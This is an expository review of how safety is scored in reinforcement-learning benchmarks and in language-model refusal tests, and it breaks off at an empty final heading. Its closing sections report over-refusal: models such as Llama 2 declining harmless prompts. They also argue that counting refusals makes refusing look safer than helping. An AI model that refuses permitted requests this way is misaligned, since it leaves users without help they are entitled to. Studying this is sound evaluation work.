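When Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019, they knew that average cost was one option among several, and cited earlier work on chance constraints, limits for the worst fraction of episodes, and separate limits for each state. But papers at the time used different environments and evaluation procedures. Some compared learning curves by eye, while others counted how often the agent entered an undesired state. This made it hard to tell which methods were better, and so which lines of research to pursue.

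"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" proposes constrained reinforcement learning as the common framework. A designer who subtracts a penalty from the reward cannot check beforehand whether the penalty matches the safety requirement. If it is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A fixed penalty also doesn't keep the agent safe during training. A limit on cost suits most safety requirements better, because reducing cost past a certain point usually makes the system no safer in practice. The paper also conjectures that a cost for striking people would transfer to new tasks more easily than a reward for assembling a particular product.

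These are good reasons to separate cost from reward and to limit cost, but they aren't reasons to limit the average rather than use a chance constraint or a per-step limit. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues combined all sources of harm into a single cost and limited its average to 25 per 1,000-step episode.

A common standard keeps each team from picking a measure on which its own method does well, but the case for using average cost as that standard is weaker. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* that average-cost limits are wrong for settings where any unsafe step could be catastrophic. Lowering the limit to nearly zero doesn't help, they say, because over thousands of steps the agent tends either to stop improving or to exceed the limit anyway. They scored five methods by the share of steps that were unsafe,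 with zero as the target.

On Zhang and colleagues' Safety Gym task, no method reached zero unsafe steps. Their own method, USL, came closest, with 1.5% of steps unsafe and a return (total reward per episode) of 6.4. A conventional method had 2.5% unsafe and a return of 12.3. Over 1,000 steps, those rates come to about 15 and 25 unsafe steps (24.7 before rounding), so both methods would pass Safety Gym's test and the conventional one would win on reward. Zhang and colleagues' standard may well be better for a robot that works beside people, but they both chose the standard and built the winning method, which is harder to do with a common benchmark.

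### The ranking rule decides the winner

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it, whatever their returns. Between two agents that keep the limit and have had the same amount of training, one ranks higher only if it is at least as good on both return and cost rate, and strictly better on one of them.

The cost rate, or cost per training step, is useful for comparing safety because a lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened, and because runs of different lengths can be compared. But an agent whose episodes alternate between 0 and 50 unsafe steps has the same cost rate as one with 25 in every episode, although the swings are clearly worse. Averaging over a very long run can also hide a dangerous start.

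They tested the rule on 18 environments, combining three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty, with three training runs in each. One of the methods was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty at every update to keep the policy within the limit throughout training. Two others were Lagrangian methods, built on the standard training algorithms PPO and TRPO. These penalize cost, raising the penalty while average cost is above the limit and lowering it while average cost is below. The scores below are relative to PPO with no limit on cost.

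| Method | Return | Cost in excess of the budget | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, but the rule ranks it last of the three because it far exceeded the cost limit. The Lagrangian methods also exceeded the limit, but only slightly, and the rule allows for noise. It doesn't rank one above the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate.

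All three methods aim at the same average-cost limit, so differing definitions of safety can't explain CPO's poor results. Ray and colleagues attribute them to approximation errors, and note that their finding contradicts the paper that introduced CPO, whose lead author, Achiam, also co-wrote the benchmark paper. They tuned the settings by hand and warn against treating the scores as the best each method can do.

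The rule can also favour an agent that achieves nothing. On the six environments with a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the budget but had an average return of zero, while CPO had a return of 0.552 and a larger excess cost than unconstrained PPO. Ranking PPO-Lagrangian above CPO is defensible, although few people would want to deploy a robot trained with either method.

### CRAX: seven methods and one budget

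Safety-Gymnasium, released in 2023, extended Safety Gym with more tasks and robots. Researchers often use it to run ready-made algorithms from the OmniSafe library, but each team still chooses its own cost limits and measures, so there is no shared standard.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved this kind of benchmark onto graphics processors. Their full evaluation took two weeks on one chip, and they estimate that the same work on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year. As a check, they trained PPO-Lagrangian on a matched running task in both systems, and in each the reward settled near 3,000 and the cost near 25. CRAX's navigation tasks are deliberately harder than the Safety-Gymnasium tasks they are based on, so scores on the two sets aren't comparable. Four of CRAX's other tasks are new.

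CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, making 24 settings. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safety methods and unconstrained PPO in each setting for 500 million steps, with ten seeds (independent training runs that start from different random numbers). They call a method safe in a setting if its average cost is below 25, and the safe method with the highest reward wins.

The seven methods are PPO-Lagrangian, Sauté RL and five others. PPOCost subtracts cost from reward, and PPO-PID adjusts the Lagrange multiplier with a PID controller. P3O raises a penalty while the policy exceeds its cost limit. FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy while bounding its expected cost, and CRPO alternates between improving reward and reducing cost.

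The first two columns of figures below are the published results. The other two rescore the same policies with a cut-off of 27.

| Method | Wins, cut-off 25 | Safe, cut-off 25 | Wins, cut-off 27 | Safe, cut-off 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 7 | 88% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 6 | 96% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 5 | 88% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 1 | 100% |
| PPO, no limit | 2 | 12% | 2 | 12% |
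| PPO-PID | 1 | 79% | 1 | 100% |
| PPOCost | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Sauté RL | 1 | 25% | 1 | 25% |

P3O wins most often, while PPO-Lagrangian most often keeps its average cost within the limit of 25. Many of the failures are only slightly over the limit. PPO-Lagrangian's only violation is an average cost of 25.3, and none of PPO-PID's five is above 26.5. On the easiest version of Point Goal, where a simple robot moves between targets, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 with a cost of 25.1, so it ranked below PPO-Lagrangian, which earned 34.3 with a cost of 24.9. The margin of error on that task is around 5% even with ten seeds, which is too large to tell which of the two really exceeds 25.

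A method can also win while barely doing the task. On the hardest version of Spider Lift, every method that stayed within the cost budget had learned to do almost nothing. P3O won with a reward of 0.1, while unconstrained PPO earned 15.6.

### Why Sauté RL failed an easier test

Sauté RL, which penalizes an agent for breaking an almost-sure limit, was safe in only six of CRAX's 24 settings. Unconstrained PPO was also safe in three of those six. In the 21 settings where PPO broke the limit, Sauté RL stayed within it only on the three versions of Reacher Reach, a task for a two-jointed arm.

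A policy that breaks an average-cost limit of 25 also breaks an almost-sure limit of 25, so Sauté's safety failures also fail the standard it was built for, not just the one Tomilin and colleagues used. Its smallest violation was an average cost of 35.1, well above the limit.

The complaint is stronger for reward, because the ranking gives no credit for unused budget. On the middle level of Reacher Reach, Sauté earned 104 with an average cost of 13, while CRPO won with 187 and a cost of 23. The published averages don't show whether Sauté kept every episode under 25. On the easiest level, Sauté had a cost of 6.2 and won even without credit for unused budget.

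In Sootla and colleagues' own tests of Sauté, only a few episodes exceeded the limit. One possible reason for the gap is discounting. CRAX's version of Sauté discounts the budget by 0.99 per step, but CRAX scores undiscounted cost. If unsafe steps are spread evenly over 1,000 steps, each counts on average for about a tenth of its full cost, so a discounted budget of 25 permits roughly

$$\frac{25}{\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{t=0}^{999} 0.99^t} \approx 250$$

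unsafe steps. The Lagrangian methods had an advantage here, because they adjust their price using the budget divided by the episode length, which is much closer to what CRAX scores.

Unless the code rescales Sauté's budget to compensate, the method could incur costs far above 25. The same calculation gives limits of about 58 for Reacher Reach, 126 for Spider Lift and 500 for tasks with 2,000 steps. All 24 of Sauté's average costs are below these limits, including 480 on Humanoid Velocity, which is far above the budget of 25. Sauté cut costs most relative to PPO on Reacher Reach and Humanoid Velocity, where PPO exceeded the higher limits at every level. These results fit the discounting explanation well, though the calculation assumes that costs are spread evenly.

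Tomilin and colleagues also varied the discount on three tasks, with three seeds each. At 0.95, the weights on all steps sum to at most 20, so a budget of 25 can never run out if no step has a cost above 1. Sauté's average costs were between 84 and 102 at that setting, which the researchers describe as ignoring the constraint. At 0.999, its average costs fell to between 0.2 and 11.4, but its reward on Point Goal dropped from 34.6 to −0.6. Raising the penalty from 1 to 20 had a similar effect. So Sauté could have passed the safety test with different settings, but none of those tried would have made it competitive on Point Goal. The researchers changed one setting at a time, and a combination might do better.

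Sauté also performed poorly in *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a benchmark of six tasks built on the video game Doom, where it exceeded the budget on several tasks. On the hardest version of a task that involves jumping between platforms over lava, its average cost was 247, compared with 53 for PPO-Lagrangian and 49 for PPO-PID. But Tomilin led both projects, so this is only partly independent evidence. The 25% figure in CRAX is good evidence that one configuration of Sauté was unsafe, but much weaker evidence about the method in general.

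### What changes with a different yardstick

A few experiments measure something other than final average cost. One, in CRAX, tracks how far four of the methods exceeded the budget during training. P3O, the method with the most wins, did worst on this measure in seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level. On Humanoid Velocity, its average overshoot during training was larger than the budget itself. Overshoot during training may not matter to a team that trains in a simulator, but it would give a team training a real robot good reason to prefer another method.

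Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, measure how long violations last. Their argument is that a long stay in a dangerous area is worse than the same number of brief visits, and that brief visits along the edge teach the agent more about where the danger begins. For each batch $D$ of training episodes they calculate

$$\text{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}$$

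where $d_\tau^{\max}$ is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in episode $\tau$ and $l_\tau$ is the episode's length. They then average the highest of these values within each third of training. If an episode has 1,000 steps, 100 isolated unsafe steps score 0.001 and 100 in a row score 0.1.

The paper's clearest case comes from Circle2D, its own small navigation task. At the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, 0.11. But in the last third of training, CPO's consecutive-cost score was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so WCSAC's violations lasted much longer. These figures average only three seeds. CPO's score also takes the worst of ten episodes per batch, while WCSAC's takes the worst of one. That difference should make CPO look worse, so it doesn't explain WCSAC's higher score.

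On a Safety-Gymnasium task, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost rate than SAC-Lagrangian (0.17 against 0.33) but a much higher consecutive-cost score late in training (0.58 against 0.21). The two measures rank the methods in opposite order, but the consecutive-cost scores are not directly comparable, because TRPO-Lagrangian's is the worst of 20 episodes and SAC-Lagrangian's is the worst of one. That difference may explain some of the gap.

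The consecutive-cost score can also rank the wrong agent as safer. On an easier level of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian had twice CPO's cost rate (0.24 against 0.12) but a lower consecutive-cost score at the end of training (0.22 against 0.35), with equal batch sizes. TRPO-Lagrangian had learned to drive straight through the forbidden area by the shortest route. Its final policy averaged about nine unsafe steps in episodes of up to 50, nearly double the limit of five. Eckel and colleagues recognize the problem and advise reading the score alongside the average cost.

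HASARD has versions of its tasks with hard constraints, in which any violation has an immediate consequence. In the lava task, the ordinary agent starts with 1,000 health points and loses one for each step on lava. In the hard version, it loses all its remaining health at the first touch and the episode ends. If cost is still the health lost, then

$$\text{average cost} = 1000 \times \text{probability of touching lava}$$

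An average-cost budget of 50 would therefore be exactly a chance constraint of 5%. But the hard version also changes the task, because an agent that touches lava can't keep collecting items. Either change could explain a difference in rankings between the two versions.

The size of the budget also matters. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) train agents that must work out the safety limit from people's comparisons of pairs of episodes. On Safety-Gymnasium, the budget is 5 for three running tasks and 20, 35 and 40 for three navigation tasks. Among the three methods that learn the limit this way, theirs has the highest return within the budget on five of the six tasks.

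If the same published averages were rescored with a budget of 25 on every task, Li and colleagues' method would win only one. On the three running tasks, a rival whose average cost was slightly over 5 on two of them would easily pass and win all three on return. On the navigation tasks with original budgets of 35 and 40, their method would fail, and a very cautious rival would win by default with a return of 1.07 on one and −2.01 on the other. Rescoring shows how much the number of wins can depend on the budget, but it is unfair to Li and colleagues because their agents learned from labels that reflected the original budgets. A proper test would need new labels and new training.

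### Reward plotted against budget

A better way to report results is to train each method at several budgets and plot its reward against the budget. If one method's curve is higher everywhere, the choice of budget doesn't affect the ranking. If the curves cross, readers can see where and choose the method that does best at the budget they need. Near misses also matter less, because a method that narrowly exceeds a budget of 25 can still be judged by its results at 15 and 35.

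Such curves allow a fairer comparison for strict methods. For example, Sauté, which had an average cost of 13 on Reacher Reach, could be compared with an average-cost method trained to a budget of 13 instead of 25.

Tomilin and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment in CRAX, training PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. The method adapted to each budget on every task. Tightening the budget by 10 reduced the reward much more than loosening it by 10 increased it. HASARD also varied the budget for PPO-Lagrangian and found that stricter limits lowered the reward, in some tasks out of proportion to the change.

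The asymmetry in CRAX is what theory predicts for an average-cost limit. Let $R^*(d)$ be the highest average reward possible with budget $d$. An agent could toss a coin before each episode and follow the best policy for a budget of 15 on heads and the best policy for 35 on tails. Its average cost would be at most 25, and its average reward would be halfway between the two. The best policy for 25 must do at least as well, so

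$$R^*(25) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left[R^*(15) + R^*(35)\right]$$

Rearranging gives $R^*(25) - R^*(15) \ge R^*(35) - R^*(25)$, so tightening the limit from 25 to 15 loses at least as much as loosening it to 35 gains. The coin toss doesn't work under an almost-sure limit of 25, because any episode with a cost of 35 breaks that limit, however low the cost of the other episodes. The curve for an almost-sure method can therefore have a different shape.

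Both sweeps cover only one method, so they can't show whether any rankings change with the budget. A sweep of average-cost budgets also doesn't show how often a policy has a very bad episode, but evaluators could report that with almost no extra work. CRAX already runs 128 evaluation episodes for each final policy, enough to estimate roughly what share have a cost above 25. That isn't enough to confirm an almost-sure limit, since a policy that exceeds the budget in 2% of episodes has about a 7.5% chance of showing no violations in 128.

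### Seeds and settings

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of a safety definition on a ranking is to keep the trained policies fixed and change only the measure. Some surprising rankings have other causes. If a ranking changes while the measure stays the same, the definition did not cause the change.

Methods ranked differently on HASARD and CRAX, two benchmarks that Tomilin led, even though both score final average cost. PPO-PID was arguably the best method on HASARD but won only one of 24 settings in CRAX. P3O exceeded the budget on several HASARD tasks but won the most settings in CRAX. The definition of safety can't explain these differences because it is the same in both benchmarks, but the tasks, the agents' observations and the software all differ and could each have contributed.

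Scores also depend heavily on chance. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 random seeds on the easiest level of each CRAX task and measured how the 95% margin of error shrank as they added seeds. The margin was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten, it ranged from about 5% on the easiest tasks to 30% on the hardest. On two tasks, the margin was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar scores. Safety Gym's results and those of Eckel and colleagues are both based on three seeds, so small differences between methods in either deserve little weight.

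Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. PPO has a clip setting, which limits how much a single update can change the policy and doesn't directly involve cost. The main CRAX results use a value of 0.3, from a configuration other researchers had tuned for unconstrained running tasks. On the easiest version of Point Push, where a robot pushes a block to a target, lowering the clip setting to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O to about 81, from a range of 25 to 34. FOCOPS, which doesn't use the setting, had ranked first on that task in the main results with a reward of 64.

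The three improved methods had average costs of 24.9, 25.1 and 25.9. With a strict cut-off of 25, PPO-Lagrangian would replace FOCOPS as the winner, and the other two would count as unsafe.

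## Per-step methods judged by average episode cost

Sauté RL, a strict method, did badly on tests of average cost. Other strict methods do well on them, but their developers sometimes describe the results in terms that suit a much harder test. The clearest examples come from DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a standard benchmark for agents that learn offline, from recorded data. Some methods tested on DSRL aim to keep every step safe, but the benchmark scores every method by average cost per episode.

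### How DSRL scores a policy

DSRL supplies recordings of robots and vehicles in three simulators, including safe and unsafe episodes. In Safety-Gymnasium, a robot must reach goals without entering hazard areas, or run without exceeding a speed limit. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, a ball, car, drone or "ant" moves forward or in a circle, and incurs a cost if it leaves a safe region or, in some tasks, goes too fast. In MetaDrive, a car must reach its destination without hitting other vehicles or leaving the road.

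An algorithm learns only from the recordings. The tester then runs the finished policy in the simulator and divides its total cost per episode, $C_\pi$, by the cost budget $\kappa$:

$$\text{normalized cost} = \frac{C_\pi}{\kappa}$$

A policy counts as safe if its normalized cost, averaged over the test episodes, is at most 1. The return is also normalized, so that 0 is the lowest return in the recordings and 1 is the highest.

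Dividing cost by the budget puts tasks with different budgets on the same scale, but it also makes the budget easy to overlook. If each unsafe step costs 1, a normalized cost of 0.9 means an average of 4.5 unsafe steps per episode when the budget is 5 and 18 when it is 20.

### What FOCAL tries to guarantee

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents FOCAL, a method based on whether a state can be kept safe at every future step. For example, a car approaching a wall at walking pace can still stop, but at motorway speed it may be certain to crash even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

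To formalize this, they set $h(s) = -1$ if state $s$ is safe and $h(s) = 25$ if it is unsafe, and define

$$V_h^*(s) = \min_{\pi} \max_{t} h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

The maximum is taken over the episode and gives the value at its worst moment, and the minimum is taken over policies and gives that value for the policy whose worst moment is least bad. If $V_h^*(s)$ is zero or less, some policy can avoid every violation from $s$ onwards, and $s$ is called feasible.

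FOCAL can't try out policies, so it estimates this value from the recordings. It works backwards from each recorded step to the one before:

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s), V_h(s')\}$$

Here $s'$ is the state that followed action $a$, and $V_h(s)$ is close to the lowest $Q_h$ among the actions recorded in similar states. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, which makes distant dangers count for less. If a violation is unavoidable but $k$ steps away, the formula gives a value of $26\gamma^k - 1$, which drops below zero when $k$ passes 324, so even a perfectly learned estimate would class such a state as feasible. This probably matters little in practice, because violations rarely become unavoidable that far ahead.

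During training, FOCAL pushes the policy towards higher reward in states that look feasible and towards smaller violations in states that don't, while keeping it close to the recorded actions. When the policy runs, it generates 16 candidate actions at each step and discards those that look unsafe. It then takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward, or the least dangerous of the 16 if all were discarded.

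This procedure has no cost budget, since a single unsafe step is a failure. The test, however, allows an average cost of 10 per episode on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 on the others.

### What FOCAL's results show

FOCAL met DSRL's limit on average cost on all 26 tasks, but this doesn't show that every step was safe. Keswani and colleagues explain in their experiments section that DSRL limits average cost and that their results don't show per-step safety for any method. They also say in their conclusion that FOCAL doesn't guarantee per-step safety once deployed. The abstract is easy to misread on this point because it defines feasibility as meeting the constraints at every future step, then shortly afterward reports that FOCAL "satisfies the constraints on all evaluated tasks".

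FOCAL's published average cost was above zero on 16 of the 26 tasks, so some steps were unsafe in each of those 16. On a MetaDrive task with medium road difficulty and medium traffic, its average cost was 4.7 per drive, just under the budget of 5.

The other ten tasks have a listed cost of 0.00, averaged over 60 episodes, but even this doesn't establish safety at every step. One of them is CarCircle, in which a car drives in a circle inside a safe region. In an appendix, Keswani and colleagues check FOCAL's feasibility estimates against what happened later in the same episode. The error rates for CarCircle imply that about 970 of the 6,000 steps checked were unsafe or came before a violation. The 6,000 steps make up 20 episodes of 300 steps each, so at least four episodes must have contained a violation. The listed cost and the error rates evidently come from different test runs, because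 four unsafe steps in 60 episodes would have produced a listed cost of 0.01.

The same check shows why violations still occur. FOCAL had classed the action as feasible in 12.5% of the steps that led to a violation on CarCircle, and in 22.1% and 25.7% on two other tasks. No violations occurred on two speed-limit tasks.

The table counts tasks using the averages that Keswani and colleagues published for FOCAL and seven other methods. One of the seven, FISOR, is an earlier per-step method. CDT, CPQ, COptiDICE and BCQ-Lag try to keep average cost within a limit. LSPC uses the same kind of generative model as FOCAL, and BC simply imitates all the recordings. Tied methods each get credit in the last column.

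| Method | Average cost within budget | Average cost of 0.00 | Highest return among methods within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 26 | 10 | 11 |
| FISOR | 26 | 7 | 7 |
| LSPC | 15 | 4 | 7 |
| CPQ | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| CDT | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| COptiDICE | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| BCQ-Lag | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BC | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FOCAL and FISOR lead on both measures of cost, which is good evidence that they are safer than the alternatives on these tasks, but not that either achieves the per-step safety it was designed for. FOCAL would fail more than half the tasks if the test required an average cost of zero.

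That would be a demanding test. Keswani and colleagues report that on three of the speed-limit tasks, fewer than 3% of the recorded episodes had no violations, so a method that learns from these recordings has very few complete examples of the behavior it is supposed to produce.

### The budgets came from FISOR

FOCAL takes its feasibility estimate and its budgets from FISOR, which Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. They call average-cost limits unacceptable where safety is critical, and say that the best budget varies between tasks and takes engineering judgement to choose. They designed FISOR to aim for zero violations instead.

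Yet Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on DSRL, and in their abstract they call it "the only method that can guarantee safety satisfaction in all tasks". "Guarantee" is too strong a word for averages from simulations, especially since they reject averages as a standard of safety in the same paper. When Keswani and colleagues ran FISOR, its average cost was above zero on 19 of the 26 tasks. On one of these, in which a two-legged robot runs under a speed limit, its average cost was 9.7 against a budget of 10.

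The budgets of 10 and 5 are low. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) lists DSRL's usual thresholds for the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks as 10, 20 and 40, so FISOR's budget of 5 on those tasks is half the strictest threshold. A low budget is a reasonable compromise for anyone who wants zero violations but has to use an average-cost benchmark, though it makes the test much harder for methods designed to use a budget.

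The four average-cost methods did badly under FISOR's budgets. CPQ passed the most tasks of the four, but on all 12 its normalized return was zero or less, which means it did no better than the worst recorded episode.

How badly they did depends on the budget. Haroon and Fleming trained CDT, which takes a target cost as an input, on five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. With a target of 2, its average costs ranged from 0.1 to 9.4, so it passed all five at their budget of 10. At FISOR's budget of 5, the same policies would pass only one.

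The MetaDrive results are just as sensitive to the budget. At a budget of 5, LSPC has the highest return among passing methods on three of the nine tasks. At a budget of 10, the same published averages would give it the highest return among passing methods on eight. FOCAL and FISOR don't use the budget in training, so a higher one wouldn't have changed their policies. LSPC might have done better still if trained for the higher budget.

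### How the mismatch cuts both ways

Suppose three delivery robots are tested in episodes of 1,000 steps, with a budget of 10 unsafe steps per episode. The makers of the first two robots wanted no unsafe steps, while the maker of the third wanted an average of no more than 10 per episode.

| Robot | Unsafe steps | Average cost | Normalized cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None in any episode | 0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
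| Second | 200 in 4% of episodes, none in the rest | 8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Third | 9 in every episode | 9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

All three count as safe, and the benchmark ranks them in reverse order of how well they would do on a per-step test. The second robot gets undeserved credit. Its maker can truthfully report that a method designed for per-step safety passed the benchmark, although the method violates per-step safety in one episode out of 25.

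The third robot deserves to win under the rules, because it used an allowance the test gave it. Like Sauté's developers, the first robot's maker complains that unused budget earns no credit. Cutting the budget to 5 would make the first robot the winner, but a robot with 200 unsafe steps in 2% of episodes would still pass.

Both effects appear in the FOCAL results. On the Ant speed-limit task, CDT had a return of 0.98 with an average cost of 9.1, while FOCAL had a return of 0.81 with a cost of 0.00. On a swimming task, LSPC had a return of 0.62 with a cost of 6.2, while FOCAL had a return of 0.13 with a cost of 0.00. CDT and LSPC are the better choices on these tasks if a cost of 10 is tolerable, but FOCAL is better if every step needs to be safe.

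The mismatch can distort even a comparison between two strict methods. On the MetaDrive task where FOCAL averaged a cost of 4.7, FISOR averaged 0.4. FISOR came much closer to the goal that both methods share, but FOCAL ranked higher because its return was 0.65 and FISOR's was 0.39.

### Choosing comparable baselines

One way to avoid these problems is to compare only methods that have the same goal. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in evaluating a method called PLS. PLS first trains CDT on recorded data, then runs the resulting policy in the real environment and cautiously adjusts CDT's two input targets, one for return and one for cost.

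The experiments compare PLS with six offline methods, all tested against an average-cost limit. They leave out standard online methods because these often break the limit during training and pursue different objectives. Some safe-exploration methods have similar goals to PLS but rely on assumptions that don't hold in these experiments, such as known and deterministic dynamics or an emergency policy that can reset the agent.

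These are good reasons, and the comparison is easier to interpret than one that mixes per-step and average-cost methods. With a budget of 20, PLS was the only method to pass all nine tasks. But the comparison isn't fair in every respect, even with a shared safety definition, because PLS could adjust its targets by trying them out, while the CDT baseline had its cost target fixed at the budget. Haroon and Fleming's experiment suggests that this matters, since lowering the target was enough to bring CDT within budget on all five of their Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks.

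The claims are also worded more strongly than the test supports. Wachi and colleagues say that PLS keeps a policy safe from learning to operation, but their theorem guarantees only that, with high probability, every policy PLS deploys has an *expected* cost within the budget. "High probability" concerns the chance that PLS misjudges a policy's average cost, and does not directly limit the share of episodes that go badly. They also acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments may occur, because the guarantee is probabilistic and the statistical model behind it may be inaccurate.

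### Reporting more than the average

Haroon and Fleming also judge policies by average cost, but their other results show what the average leaves out. Their method uses comparisons of short clips to learn which recorded episodes look safest, and selects those. It then uses 200 yes-or-no labels to check that no more than a set share of the selected episodes exceeded the budget, and trains a policy to imitate them. With budgets of 20 and 25, the policies passed on 12 of 15 tasks.

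CPQ passed on four tasks, but on three of them its reward collapsed while its cost was low or near zero. Its reward was 33 on a walking task where imitating all the recordings earned about 2,700, 4 on a swimming task where imitation earned 120, and −3,000 on a third task where imitation earned 2,876. It did useful work within the budget only on the fourth task.

They found the same problem in their own method. On DroneRun, a task in Bullet-Safety-Gym, the method reduced the cost to zero, but its reward was only 42, compared with 383 for plain imitation. They call this safety through collapse and say that their method cannot detect it. In a table that listed only which methods passed, DroneRun would appear as a success.

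They also estimated how often an episode exceeded the budget. Across the 15 tasks, the upper limit of their estimate was 22% of episodes for their own method and 24% for a policy that imitates only recordings known to be within budget. On one navigation task, their policy passed with an average cost of 20.8 against a budget of 25, but as many as 32% of its episodes may have exceeded the budget.

The method's formal guarantee explicitly covers the training data but not the policy. On the swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected recordings exceeded the budget, below the 25% limit, but the resulting policy had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20.

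### Is consistency a good enough reason?

Keswani and colleagues say they kept the DSRL protocol so that readers could compare FOCAL consistently with existing methods. A shared test is useful because, as with Safety Gym, it keeps a team from choosing a test that suits its own method.

But evaluations on DSRL are only partly consistent, because papers set different cost budgets. FOCAL and FISOR both use budgets of 10 and 5, the main PLS results use 20, and Haroon and Fleming use 20 and 25 on most tasks and 10 on the rest. The same policy can therefore count as safe in one paper and unsafe in another. FOCAL's evaluation is consistent with FISOR's, but not with the literature as a whole.

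A paper can report average cost for consistency and still report other measures. Keswani and colleagues ran the other methods themselves, so they could have used the same test runs to count each method's episodes with at least one violation. That count would have measured something much closer to FOCAL's purpose, though 60 episodes per task can miss rare failures.

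## Language-model experiments on refusing and helping

The conventional measure in language-model tests also favors some methods over others. For several years, most evaluators counted a model as safe if it declined harmful requests. On that measure, a model that refuses anything suspicious scores higher than one that gives the harmless part of an answer and withholds the rest, even if the second model produces less harmful text.

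### How refusal came to stand for safety

Refusing is the simplest safe response to a harmful request. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) report in *XSTest* that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 answered unsafe prompts helpfully, so the company trained later versions to refuse them. OpenAI's content policy likewise required the model to refuse outright if a prompt seemed to seek advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, consider this approach appropriate for early models such as GPT-4 but too blunt for newer ones that reason before they answer.

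Every response to a harmful prompt is a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful answer, so

$$\text{rate of harmful output} = 1 - \text{refusal rate} - \text{rate of safe answers}$$

If a model responds to harmful prompts only with refusals or harmful answers, its harm rate is one minus its refusal rate. If models also give safe answers, ranking them by refusal rate is still correct as long as they all give safe answers equally often, but it can be wrong if those rates differ.

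Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, compared the two measures. They fine-tuned four small open models (trained them further on a particular task) and gave them 1,840 harmful prompts. One automated judge assessed whether each response complied with the request, and another, Meta's Llama Guard, assessed whether it was harmful. Models fine-tuned to follow general instructions usually complied more often than they produced harmful responses, so many responses were neither refusals nor harmful. For the smallest model, the measures often moved in opposite directions. Over five rounds of training, its harmfulness fell while its compliance rose overall, so training made it look safer by one measure and less safe by the other.

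Some of this disagreement may come from mistakes by the judges. The two measures agreed more closely for larger models, perhaps because larger models write more coherent responses. Llama Guard was unreliable on incoherent responses. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, one model answered harmful prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard flagged many of those letters as unsafe.

### What over-refusal tests added

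Röttger and colleagues built XSTest to catch models that do well on safety tests by refusing too much. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. They wrote many of the harmful prompts by changing a few words of a harmless one. For example, they changed a prompt about killing a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, into one about killing a person.

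They read every response themselves. With its original system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. A small model from the French company Mistral refused almost nothing, but it also complied with the most dangerous requests. GPT-4 did best overall, fully refusing 6.4% of the harmless prompts and all but one of the harmful ones. The scores are out of date because developers have long since replaced all these models, but they did have an effect at the time. Meta withdrew the system prompt after an early version of the paper and other criticism.

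*OR-Bench* (2024) also pairs a set of harmless prompts with a set of harmful ones. Its ranking of models by how often they reject harmful prompts has a correlation of 0.991 with the ranking from AdvBench, an older benchmark. This is strong evidence that the two benchmarks measure the same thing, willingness to refuse, but it does not show that the models that refuse most do the least harm.

*OR-Bench* also found that Anthropic's Claude 3 refused more harmless prompts than other models did, although Anthropic had reported a reduction in such refusals. Both findings can be true, because a model can refuse fewer harmless prompts than its predecessor and still refuse more than its competitors.

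Over-refusal tests added a second score, but they still count refusals. XSTest treats a response as a full refusal if it only offers alternatives, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. That is sensible when the request is harmless, but under this kind of count, a response to a harmful request earns no credit for offering a good alternative.

### An invented comparison of two models

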